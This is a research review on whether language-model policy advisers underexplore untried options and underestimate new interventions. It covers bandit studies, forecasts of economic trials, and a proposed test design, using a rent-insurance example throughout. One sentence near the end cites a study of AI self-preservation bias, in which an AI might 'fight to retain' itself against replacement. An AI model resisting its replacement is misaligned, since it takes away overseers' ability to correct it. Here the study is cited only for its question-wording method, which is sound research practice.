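Schmied and colleagues suspect that copying comes from training on text, where the most likely word after "green, green, green" is "green". Copying probably fades in larger models because they are better at using the rest of the history, including the payoffs. But the history includes payoffs only for buttons someone has played. A model that uses those payoffs well still won't press blue unless it treats the missing record as a reason to try it, and in these tests increasing model size did not make models do this.

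An adviser that merely copied earlier reports would recommend the voucher to a housing office because twenty of them had, even if evictions rose each time. A greedy adviser would notice the evictions and switch to a scheme that had worked better in another city. This is an improvement, but neither adviser would recommend rent insurance, which is untried.

Models can also settle on an option without good reason. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 chose between two planets that each yielded gold 25% of the time. At the least random setting, each model chose one planet at least 80% of the time in at least 90% of its runs. The models nearly always started with the first planet named, and finding gold early kept them there. This did not reduce their winnings, because the planets were equally good, but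 the models had no way to determine that. They also had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for reasoning.

### What training changes

Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest model further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for its winnings, which raised the share of buttons it tried by about 12 percentage points. Giving it an extra point for each untried button it pressed during training raised the share from 50% to 70%. The biggest improvement came from having the agent play every button once at the start, which needed no training. With this change, the largest model did almost as well as UCB. It could evaluate options sensibly once it had results for them, but it was poor at getting those results on its own.

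Training can also lower average losses while making the worst runs more common. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on five-machine bandits and tested them on 64 runs of 300 rounds each. They rewarded one version whenever its choice matched UCB's.

| Agent | Average payoff | Rounds on the best machine | Runs that never played the best machine from round 150 on |
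|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
| Model trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 81% | 4.7% |
| Purely greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 25% |

The trained model slightly outperformed its teacher on average, yet it gave up on the best machine for good in six runs, compared with three for UCB and none for the untrained model. These are small numbers, but the model's written reasoning supplies a mechanism. In nearly all of it, the model used a formula in which the bonus depends only on how often it has played that machine:

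$$\text{score}=\text{average payoff}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n+1)}{n}}$$

If a machine gives two poor results and is then left unused, its UCB bonus with *c* = 0.5 rises from 0.54 at round 10 to 0.84 at round 300, so it will eventually be tried again. Under the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37, so two unlucky results can rule the machine out permanently.

Chen and colleagues explain that training rewarded greedy choices because, late in a run, UCB has learned enough to mostly play the machine with the best average. An agent can therefore match most of UCB's choices by always picking that machine, and the few early rounds in which exploring matters hardly affect its score. An agency running hundreds of small programmes might accept the higher average and the occasional bad run, but a city with one housing scheme might not.

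### Labels that replace exploration

Policies have informative names, unlike buttons and planets. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) varied the options' names but not their payoffs. Their agents chose among three options that paid around 75, 50 and 25. Some agents saw random strings such as "f4tjo5" as names. Others saw "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either correctly matched to the payoffs or with the top and bottom labels swapped. The results below come from a task in which the agent recommends clothes and each option's payoff never varies. Regret is 0 for an agent that always picks the best option and 1 for one that always picks the worst.

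| Agent | Random labels | Apt labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB, which ignores labels | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Qwen and OLMo beat UCB when the labels were apt because they went straight to the best option and spent no rounds on the others. When the labels were misleading, the same behaviour kept them on the worst option, which OLMo never left. An agent that gets 25 from an option called "Highest" might reasonably expect even less from the others, but trying another option once would have corrected that expectation, and the agents had many rounds in which to do so.

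Gemini mostly explored as UCB does regardless of the labels, except when the labels drew on real knowledge of clothing and climate. In that case, its regret was 0.07 with apt labels and 0.56 with misleading ones. Austin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may rely more on such associations as tasks get harder. They ran each condition only ten times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The models also explored considerably more when the payoffs were negative (−25, −50 and −75), even though the gaps between them were the same. They seem to treat a positive payoff as good enough and a negative one as a reason to try something else. A model might therefore suggest more alternatives to a housing office that reported 40 evictions per 100 households than to one that reported 60 households housed, though the experiment did not test such wording.

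Warning models that labels might be misleading increased exploration slightly, and adding "Make sure to explore" increased it a lot. Both usually reduced regret when the labels were misleading and raised it when they were accurate. Telling an adviser to explore therefore also makes it ignore correct knowledge.

### Choosing between colleagues

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, tested a more realistic version of the problem. An agent had to pass each arithmetic question to one of two other agents, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Its instructions included a reminder that a colleague with very few attempts "may be underexplored". Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 runs of 50 rounds. In many runs the agent sent almost every question to the same colleague, often the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two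 models but still often settled on one colleague early.

Fifty rounds are too few to separate 60% from 50% reliably. Even with 25 questions for each colleague, the gap between their records would typically be off by about 14 points by chance, so ending up with the worse colleague is forgivable. The mistake was to settle after a handful of questions, when asking a few more would have done almost no harm.

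In a follow-up where the colleagues had success rates of 60% and 40%, Qwen ended up choosing the worse colleague in half the runs. Giving it the UCB formula cut this to 23%, and giving it scores from a calculator cut it to zero. Gemma failed differently, because it often calculated correctly but then didn't act on the result. A model can fail to explore because it doesn't consider exploring, can't do the calculations, or doesn't act on them.

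### Whether newer models explore better

The models in most of these experiments are small or old, but early rewards still misled GPT-5, a more capable model, in 2025. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 search a tree in which some branches give high rewards at first and then level off, while others start low and end high. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 58% of the maximum reward, compared with 94% for a rule only a few lines long.

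By late 2026 at least one model could explore very well. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it has to work out the rules by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in September with the standard set-up, in which the model keeps its own notes. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports 99.9% with OpenAI's set-up. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's announcement that Astra surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels.

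Failure to explore is therefore not a fixed limit of language models. But a player who doesn't explore in ARC-AGI-3 makes no progress, whereas a greedy agent in a bandit problem keeps earning rewards. The test shows that Astra can explore when it has to, but it is weaker evidence that Astra would explore when a familiar option already works tolerably well, as is usual in policy.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) came closer to that situation. Its agents had 60 noisy laboratory tests, simulated from real measurements, to find the best of 160,000 variants of a protein. They could use each test to try a new variant or to retest one that had looked good. The best possible final choice was worth 8.76.

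| Agent | Tests spent on repeats | Value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule that tries neighbours of its best variant | 1% | 6.09 |

GPT-6.1 Sol did best, though its lead over the simple rule may be chance. A shortage of ideas partly explains why DeepSeek tested an average of only 2.4 different variants, which looks like an extreme preference for the familiar. Most variants don't work, and the environment rejected the models' orders for those. When the researchers supplied a list of ten untried variants, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated themselves less, and their final choices improved by more than three points. An adviser that keeps recommending the voucher may likewise have nothing else to suggest, in which case giving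 it a longer list of options would help more than telling it to be bold.

Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite fault on a computer-generated problem where the best candidates were nearly equal. It spent only 14% of its tests on repeats, and in 78% of its runs it chose a winner it had tested only once. It tried plenty of new candidates but then relied on one lucky result, as a government would if it expanded rent insurance nationwide after one good year in one district. More exploration is not always better. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) similarly found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rechecked its information far more than the two strongest models did but still finished behind them.

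A model's stated plans are a poor guide to whether it explores. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose experiments on seven chemical and biological datasets. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, yet their choices clustered around combinations already in the record. Unless the models had a statistical tool, their choices were no rarer or more novel when they stated a stronger intention to explore.

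When Akke and colleagues removed the record of past experiments from the prompt, the models explored again. This partly follows from the design, since an agent that can't see what worked has nothing to exploit. But the result still suggests that the record keeps models close to what others have tried. A government that shows an adviser its past decisions, as the Emirati Cabinet plans to, could keep the adviser close to those decisions in the same way.

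### Choices that a government makes once

In a bandit problem the agent plays many rounds and can use what it learns in later ones, but a city may choose its housing scheme only once in a decade. If nobody will use the results, exploring has no value, and the greedy choice also has the highest expected value. An adviser that explores too little to do well in bandit problems could then still give good advice, provided that it had a fair estimate for the untried option. Bandit experiments rarely test whether a model can make such an estimate, because it has no information about an unplayed button, whereas it has plenty to reason from when judging an untried policy such as rent insurance.

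Frequency copying and misleading labels apply more directly to single decisions, because both can distort an agent's first choice, whether or not more choices follow.

A government can also experiment before it commits. *CrashGym* (2026) tested this with simulated market crashes, in which agents chose an action either from observation alone or after running experiments. The option to experiment lowered average regret for all four models, from 6.1 to 0.8 for Sol and from 10.0 to 1.6 for GPT-5.5, though the improvement for one of the other two could be due to chance. Letting agents choose their own experiments was not clearly better than giving them a fixed set. This fits the result from playing every button once. Recent models use evidence well when someone makes sure they get it, so an office whose procedures require a trial may not need an adviser that explores well.

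Finally, even when each city decides only once, cities as a group decide repeatedly. Suppose 50 similar cities choose one after another and can see each other's results. With the odds from the earlier two-year trial, the first city to try insurance would house an average of 5 fewer households per 100, and each of the other 49 would then house an average of 9 more.

But the first city bears the whole cost of the trial, so it would do better to let another go first. An adviser that serves only one city should therefore recommend the voucher. If all 50 advisers do this, no city will try insurance, even though no adviser has made a mistake. A national government could change this by paying the first city to run the trial, and its adviser should count the benefit to all 50 cities.

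## Forecasting trials: whether models underestimate new interventions

Before a national government pays a city to try rent insurance, it will want to know how many households the scheme is likely to keep housed. If an adviser's estimate is too low, the government may turn down a worthwhile trial even though the adviser's decision rule is sensible. Researchers can check for underestimates by having a model forecast a trial and comparing the forecast with the result.

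### Forecasts for 36 economics papers

Economists often pre-register a trial, which means publishing its design before they know the results. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six language models descriptions of pre-registered trials and asked them to forecast the effects. One trial tested an AI tutor's effect on pupils' mathematics in Sierra Leone. The results all came out after the forecasting model's knowledge cut-off, and the models could not search the web. Vivalt started with 14,103 questions and kept the 1,459 that closely matched a reported result and fitted a common scale. These came from 36 papers.

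That scale measures effects in standard deviations of the outcome. If 60% of households stay housed, the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is about 5 households in 100.

The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could forecast results only from papers released since May 2026, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.6 households in 100.

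| Basis of the forecast | Median error | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Assuming no effect | Not reported | Not reported | 0.040 |
| Other trials of the same intervention (older data) | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

Astra's errors are small partly because most effects are small. Assuming no effect at all gives a squared error only about twice as large.

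The last row shows how well precedent predicts results. It uses trials that Vivalt collected for a 2020 paper, which cover 47 pairs of an intervention and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment. Vivalt predicted each paper's result from the others. The effects in those trials were larger, which inflates the errors. After rescaling, the squared error is 0.035, and chance could explain the remaining gap between that and Astra's 0.021. Still, results for the same intervention elsewhere did not predict new results especially well, so an adviser that trusts a scheme because another city has tried it may be relying on weaker evidence than it seems.

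Some results might have been in a model's training data despite its cut-off. Vivalt therefore removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast most accurately, and every model still beat the average of the remaining papers.

Each model also gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained it 75% to 83% of the time. For GPT-5.1, the oldest, the figure was only 65%. Errors were generally larger where the ranges were wider, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard an effect was to predict. An adviser can therefore express doubt about an untried option by widening the range, without lowering the central estimate.

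### Ranking by the upper end of the range

The width of the forecast range can change which options look best. Vivalt ranked the questions twice, once by the mean forecast and once by the 90th percentile, the value that the result should exceed only one time in ten. Depending on the model, 21% to 40% of the questions in the top tenth of the first ranking were not in the top tenth of the second.

The two-year housing example shows why. Insurance averaged 55 households in 100, below the voucher's 60, but it had a 30% chance of housing 90, so its 90th percentile was 90. Insurance therefore ranks below the voucher by mean but above it by 90th percentile, and it was the better choice for a city that could return to the voucher.

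But the 90th percentile is a crude guide to what is worth trying. It would still be 90 if insurance had only a 15% chance of success, but a full-scale two-year trial is worth running only if that chance is above 25%. Vivalt's ranges also include chance variation in the trial's result. A small trial can show an unusually large effect by chance, and that possibility raises the 90th percentile without making the intervention more promising. An office choosing what to try should ask for the range of the true effect rather than the trial's result.

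### What the calibration slopes mean

A model with small errors can still be biased, because its forecasts could all be slightly too low. One check is to fit a straight line that predicts results from forecasts. If the line passes through zero, a slope of 1 means that forecasts match results on average, a slope above 1 means that they understate the size of effects, and a slope below 1 means that they exaggerate it.

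On the papers released since May, the slopes were 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Astra, and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. At those slopes, a forecast of 0.20 standard deviations would correspond to an average result of about 0.17 or 0.18. The models slightly overestimated effects, which is the opposite of what general pessimism would produce.

This interpretation assumes that the line predicts results from forecasts and not the reverse, and the published errors support that assumption. If the line predicted forecasts from results, Astra's errors would imply that its forecasts varied more than the results did, and that results rose by only about 0.63 units for each one-unit increase in the forecast. That would be hard to reconcile with Vivalt's description of the forecasts as relatively well calibrated.

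However, the slopes are weak evidence about untried options, because they count every question equally and two papers supply 594 of the 862 questions. One studied newspaper subscriptions in Brazil. The other used enquiries to American nursing homes to measure selective admissions, so it did not test a policy. The descriptions of both studies included pilot findings, which gave the models a small precedent.

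Removing every paper with pilot findings barely changed Astra's accuracy, so pilots don't explain its success. Its squared error rose from 0.021 to 0.023, compared with a rise from 0.035 to 0.038 for the other papers' average. But Vivalt did not split the results by how novel the intervention was, and the interventions ranged from incentives for taking HIV medication, a long-established idea, to conversations with a personal AI as a remedy for loneliness.

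Forecasts also tended to be better when descriptions were longer, although the pattern varied between models. This could put untried options at a disadvantage, since a scheme described only in a paragraph of a memo gives a model less information than a trial protocol does.

### Simulated respondents and unfamiliar products

Another way to forecast an experiment is to have a model play the participants. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, did this for 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would, with and without each treatment, and used the difference as the forecast. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people, but they systematically overestimated the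 size of the effects.

The correlation remained high for studies still unpublished at GPT-4's training cut-off, so memory does not explain it. But an unpublished study can test a familiar idea, so this comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4 forecasts new interventions as well as familiar ones.

An overestimate matters most when a forecast is compared with a measurement. The city has measured the voucher's results, but the figure for insurance is a model's forecast. If the model generally exaggerates effects, insurance will look better than it should.

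An older paper on consumers, *Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025), tested unfamiliar options directly. It had GPT-3.5 Turbo choose between products as a shopper would, then worked out how much the simulated shoppers would pay for each feature. It compared these amounts with surveys of about 300 people per study. Some features were hypothetical, including pancake and cucumber toothpaste and a projector built into a laptop.

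The model's estimates favoured both new flavours, but people disliked them. People would have needed a discount of about $7 to accept pancake toothpaste instead of mint. The model estimated the projector's value at about $1,074, roughly three times as much as people did. Its estimates were more accurate for existing features such as storage and memory, though still not free of mistakes.

These errors favoured new options. Later models may not make them, since GPT-4o valued the projector at $333, close to the human figure. After training on answers about ordinary toothpaste, GPT-3.5 rated the new flavours unfavourably, as people did, even though the answers didn't mention those flavours. But Brand and colleagues found no similar gains for new product categories. After training on answers about laptops, the model's valuations of most tablet features moved further from people's. Such training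 may therefore not help with rent insurance, which is more like a new product category than a new flavour.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

Machine learning allows more tests, because an experiment can take minutes. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to small programs, such as one that identifies dog breeds. Half the changes were meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49).

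Bansal and colleagues fitted lines that predict forecasts from outcomes and found slopes between 0.21 and 0.61. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a slope below 1 in that direction, so a slope below 1 doesn't by itself establish their conclusion that every model systematically underestimated the size of the changes.

Suppose a forecaster predicts +1 for two ideas, which turn out at +2 and 0, and −1 for two others, which turn out at 0 and −2. Each pair's average result matches its forecast, so the slope for predicting results from forecasts is 1. The slope for predicting forecasts from results is only 0.5, because the best and worst ideas had forecasts half as large as their results. The forecaster therefore seems too timid only when the ideas are sorted by how well they did, which can't be known in advance.

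The two slopes multiply to R², so the more useful one is easy to recover. For Opus 5.5 it is

$$\frac{R^2}{\text{slope of forecasts on results}}=\frac{0.49}{0.61}\approx 0.80$$

and for the other four models it lies between about 0.6 and 0.7. When Opus predicted an improvement of one unit, the actual improvement therefore averaged about 0.8. Someone deciding whether to run an experiment knows the forecast and not the outcome, and from that position the models exaggerated.

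The models that proposed the ideas also had to label each one "safe" or "aggressive", but Bansal and colleagues report no results by label. Such results would still not reliably show how models judge untried ideas, because an aggressive idea may have been tried before.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much past results help a model predict the effects of changes that have no record of their own. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of changes to how developers train language models. In one test, covering five training set-ups, it saw either no past results or 244 results from the other four set-ups. None of those results involved the change in question or a near-duplicate. Seeing them raised the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings from 0.63 to 0.73. In a separate test, seeing results for other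 changes in the same set-up raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.77.

A model can therefore learn about an untried option from the records of other options, but those records can also mislead. A simple program that averaged the most similar past cases predicted that one variant of a training method called Muon would help, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The variant made the results worse because the set-up already used Muon. Opus predicted the harm almost exactly without seeing any records.

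These rankings measure accuracy, though. Lower accuracy on unfamiliar changes would not show that the model underrates them, since its errors could be larger in both directions.

### Policies with surprising results

A new policy may also work in a way nobody expects. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 well-known policy findings, some of them counter-intuitive. In one of these, a day-care centre began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased, apparently because parents came to treat the fine as a price.

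For 26 of the findings, the models had to classify the policy's effect as an increase, a decrease or no significant change. Asking them to reason step by step raised accuracy by 27 percentage points on the obvious cases but by only 14 on the counter-intuitive ones. He concludes that reasoning only partly overcomes a model's first intuition.

Yet across all the prompts, the models were right about 69% of the time on counter-intuitive cases and 68% on obvious ones. The averages that He reports for each type of prompt show how both results can be true. With a plain question, accuracy was about 70% on both kinds of case. Step-by-step reasoning raised it to at least 96% on the obvious cases and to 84% on the counter-intuitive ones. But with two other prompts, one casting the model as an expert econometrician and one claiming that analysts had found no effect, accuracy was roughly 37% on the obvious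 cases and 53% on the counter-intuitive ones. The similar overall averages therefore depend on which prompts He included.

The econometrician prompt is more relevant to untried options. Of the wrong answers models gave with this prompt, 65% were "no significant change". A housing office that tells its AI adviser to act as a cautious expert might get that answer about any scheme, old or new.

These findings depend on eight counter-intuitive cases. If the models had always been right about the day-care fines, instead of 39% of the time, the group's average would have risen by almost eight points. Three people who checked the categories agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The other 13 counter-intuitive cases were yes/no questions with the answer "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" would have done well on them.

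The policies were also far from untried. A fine for lateness, for example, is a familiar idea that had a surprising effect. He chose studies prominent enough to appear in training data, so the benchmark shows whether models can recall and explain surprising results, but not whether they would have predicted them.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly would not fix such errors. Taking the majority of ten answers raised He's figure for the counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 72%. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports a similar pattern for an older model tested on 276 field experiments. The model was nearly always right about 71% of the conclusions and nearly always wrong about 18%, and it had particular trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

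### The missing analysis: signed error by precedent

None of these studies compares signed error, which shows whether a forecast was too high or too low, between tried and untried interventions. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists accuracy outside current scientific knowledge as one of five open challenges for simulating people, but accuracy alone would not show whether models underestimate new interventions.

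The analysis itself would be simple. For each trial *i*, orient the outcome so that a higher number is better. Let *f* be the forecast and *y* the result, and let *N* be 1 if nobody had tried the intervention before and 0 otherwise. Then fit

$$y_i-f_i=\alpha+\beta N_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here α is how much the model underestimates tried interventions on average, β is how much more it underestimates untried ones, and ε is the remaining error. The table uses invented averages, in standard deviations.

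| Tried: forecast and result | Untried: forecast and result | β | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.04 and 0.04 | 0 | Justified caution |
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.04 and 0.08 | 0.04 | Underestimates untried options |
| 0.06 and 0.10 | 0.04 and 0.08 | 0 | Underestimates everything |
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.04 | −0.06 | Overestimates untried options |

The first two models make identical forecasts, and we need the results of real trials to see that one of them is biased. If new interventions usually disappoint, a model that predicts small effects for them will have no signed error on average.

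The hard part is deciding what counts as untried. People would have to classify each intervention without seeing the forecasts or results, using only what was known at the model's cut-off. Several levels would be better than two, for example tried in the same setting, tried elsewhere, made of parts tried separately, and without close precedent. *TasteVal* (2026), a possible template, sorted 540 machine-learning experiments proposed by 18 AI models into four classes, including one for experiments that follow an existing recipe and one for "invented" experiments. It found no invented experiments, even among about 1,600 more from the most successful runs, so people may need to supply the untried interventions for a study.

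It would also need many trials. Questions from the same paper usually concern the same intervention, so the number of papers matters more than the number of questions. With errors as large as Astra's, reliably detecting a β of 0.05, or about 2.5 households in 100, could take around 130 papers of each kind. Fewer might be enough, because errors within a paper partly cancel out.

Registered trials also leave out options that nobody thought worth testing, so a model could forecast funded trials without bias and still underrate a scheme that was never funded. Even so, Vivalt has kept the questions, forecasts and results, so researchers could code the existing papers for precedent now. With only 36 papers, they would probably detect only a large bias.

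## How to test an adviser for the bias

Coding past trials for precedent would test only an adviser's forecasts. To also test whether the adviser raises and recommends untried options, an evaluator needs questions that vary an option's history but keep its merits the same.

### Changing one property at a time

Invented schemes work better for such questions than real policies because their only history is the one in the question. An adviser's training data contains decades of research on rent vouchers, for example, so telling it that no city has tried them would contradict that research. The evaluator should first ask the adviser, in a separate chat, to name any precedent for each scheme, and drop any scheme for which it names a real one.

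Take rent insurance again. The evaluator writes two versions of each of the four properties that people tend to confuse.

| Property | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| In place here? | The city adopted it last month and has no results yet | The city does not have it |
| Tried elsewhere? | Three other cities have run it | No other city has run it |
| Takes action? | It will run next year only if the council votes for it | It will run next year unless the council votes against it |
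| Familiar wording? | "Rent insurance" | "A contingent tenancy reserve" |

All 16 combinations of these are possible. A scheme already in place may need a vote, like the expiring voucher law, and a scheme the city lacks may not need one because a state law will introduce it by default. The Waterloo experiment varied only whether a plan existed, so it could not separate these influences.

Holding the evidence equal is harder, because a scheme that three cities have run would normally come with results. The evaluator can say that an independent panel has considered everything known about the scheme, expects it to house 62 households in 100 and puts the likely range at 57 to 67. The adviser also needs to be told that the panel's past forecasts were equally accurate for tried and untried schemes, because otherwise the adviser could reasonably trust the forecast for an untried scheme less.

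The paired texts should also match in length and form. *CogBias* trained a simple classifier to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether a prompt contained a trigger for bias. The classifier succeeded almost perfectly, even at the model's first layer, where little processing of meaning has taken place. Every neutral prompt began with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully, and the classifier had probably learned to detect that instead. *CogBias* then rewrote the prompts so that both kinds contained guidance of equal length. By the same reasoning, "No other city has run it" should be paired with "Three other cities have run it", not with a text that leaves out whether other cities have run it.

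### Raising, estimating and recommending

An untried option can lose out before anyone compares it with another, so the test needs a separate score for each stage.

To test whether the adviser raises untried options, housing experts first agree on ten sound schemes for a problem, five with a precedent and five without. The evaluator then describes only the problem to the adviser, asks for five ideas, and counts how many schemes from each group it mentions. People also find schemes with a precedent easier to think of, so other experts who have not seen the list should answer the same request for comparison.

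To test the estimates, the evaluator describes a scheme without the panel's forecast and asks the adviser how many households it would house. In some chats, the adviser is told that three cities have run the scheme but not yet published results, and in others that no city has run it. A gap between the estimates shows how much the adviser infers from the fact that a trial exists. Some gap may be justified, since three cities presumably saw promise in the scheme. To tell which estimate is closer to the truth, the evaluator needs real results, scored for signed error as in the forecasting studies.

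For recommendations, the evaluator supplies the panel's forecasts and asks the adviser to choose between two schemes.

Each stage should take place in a new chat, because models tend to stick to their own earlier answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that this tendency disappeared when researchers told a model that the earlier answer came from a different model. It then switched answers in 33.2% of cases when the earlier answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that chance could explain. In a single chat, a low estimate for rent insurance could lead the adviser to reject it later, even after it saw the panel's higher forecast. But officials use single chats, so a single-chat version is worth running as well.

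### Calculating the required premium

Suppose the adviser chooses between rent insurance and a comparison scheme that has worked in other cities. The evaluator varies the forecasts so that insurance is sometimes better and sometimes worse, and describes it as tried in half the questions and untried in the rest. The evaluator then fits

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=a+bD-cU$$

where *P* is the probability that the adviser recommends insurance. *D* is the advantage of insurance in percentage points, or households per 100, and *U* is 1 if the question describes insurance as untried and 0 if it describes it as tried. The coefficient *b* measures how strongly the adviser responds to benefits, *c* measures how much being untried counts against insurance, and *a* captures any other tilt towards one scheme.

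To make up for being untried, insurance needs enough extra benefit for *bD* to rise by *c*. The required premium is therefore *c*/*b*. If *b* is 0.5 per percentage point and *c* is 1.5, it is 1.5/0.5, or 3 points. With *a* at zero, the adviser would behave like this:

| Advantage of insurance | Recommended if tried | Recommended if untried |
|---|---|---|
| −3 points | 18% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 18% |
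| 3 points | 82% | 50% |
| 6 points | 95% | 82% |

An untried scheme needs a 3-point advantage to do as well as a tried one. The row for equal merits alone can't show the size of this premium, because it would look the same if *b* were 0.1 and the premium were 15 points. A study that compares only equally good options can therefore detect a bias, but can't measure how large an advantage would offset it. The estimate of *c*/*b* becomes very unstable when *b* is close to zero, so the evaluator should report a range for it.

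Adding a term for each of the other three properties measures their effects in the same way. An adviser might require 3 extra households because a scheme is untried, 2 because it needs a vote and 1 because its name is unfamiliar. Terms for combinations of properties would show, for instance, whether being untried has a larger effect when the scheme also needs a vote.

If both schemes have the same range of likely results, the same costs and the same prospects for learning, none of the decision rules discussed earlier justifies a premium, so all 3 points are bias. In practice, the untried scheme usually has the wider range, so a second version of the test should include that difference. Suppose the comparison scheme reliably houses 60 households in 100, while the result for insurance is equally likely to be 5 above or 5 below its average.

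| Rule the adviser should follow | Justified premium | Unjustified part of a 3-point premium |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 5 | −2 |
| Expected value, one year | 0 | 3 |
| Minimax regret, without splitting | 0 | 3 |
| Expected value, two years with a free return | −1.7 | 4.7 |

The last justified premium comes from the same reasoning as the earlier two-year trial. If insurance averages 58.3, trying it houses an average of 1.7 fewer households in the first year. Half the time it turns out to house 63.3, a gain of 3.3 in the second year, so the average gain is 1.7, which exactly offsets the first-year loss. An adviser with a premium of 3 is too cautious by most of these rules but too bold by maximin, so the evaluator has to choose the rule before seeing the answers.

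A smaller premium does not guarantee better advice. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that picked answers at random, and the program showed no bias on average. The smallest Llama model in the study also had a surprisingly low average bias, but it failed to choose any option in a third of cases.

An adviser with the bias can still give better advice than one without it. Suppose one adviser has no premium but a *b* of only 0.05. When one scheme is better by 10 households, it recommends that scheme 62% of the time. The adviser with the 3-point premium and a *b* of 0.5 recommends the better scheme 97% of the time when that scheme is untried and almost always when it is tried, so a city should prefer the biased adviser. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* adds that correcting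 a bias is never neutral, because someone must decide what the corrected answer should be. The table of rules shows the same problem, since a premium of zero is correct under only two of the four.

### Controls for order, wording and labels

A fixed order or set of labels can make an adviser look biased when it isn't. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier test in which models chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. When they kept the same dilemmas but changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of Llama 2's apparent preferences reversed, including those about age and status, because it now almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

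They also found that the earlier test had distributed attributes unevenly between the two labels. The housing test could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an adviser picks (B) 80% of the time whatever it contains, and the untried scheme is (A) in 70% of the questions. The adviser then picks the untried scheme in 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38% of cases and seems biased against it. If the untried scheme is (A) in exactly half the questions, the adviser picks it 50% of the time. Every question should therefore appear in both orders and with the labels exchanged.

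The evaluator should also reword questions so that "yes" and "no" swap meanings, as in the roommate questions, to catch advisers that favour one word. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with questions about an organisation that may replace one AI system with another, such as "Should we make this switch?" and "Should we fight to retain it?" For rent insurance, the two questions would be "Should the council adopt it?" and "Should the council turn it down?"

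The evaluator also needs to test labels that carry no real information. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) used two invented currencies, Tanas and Tenits, and varied which one people supposedly preferred. It also swapped the names, so neither name could explain the result by itself. The models strongly favoured whichever currency people were said to prefer. The housing test should likewise swap names such as "Scheme K" and "Scheme L". Some questions should also replace the scheme's history with an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the proposal's folder. If that fact changes the recommendations as much as the word "untried" does, the adviser is responding to any remark about a scheme, and *c* does not measure a bias against untried options.

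Finally, human experts should answer the same questions. Their answers can expose faults in the questions, though they aren't necessarily correct, since the experts may share the bias. If housing officials also demand 3 extra households after learning that the evidence is equal, they may have spotted a reason for caution that the evaluator missed, and they can explain it. If they demand none, such a reason is less likely to explain the adviser's demand.

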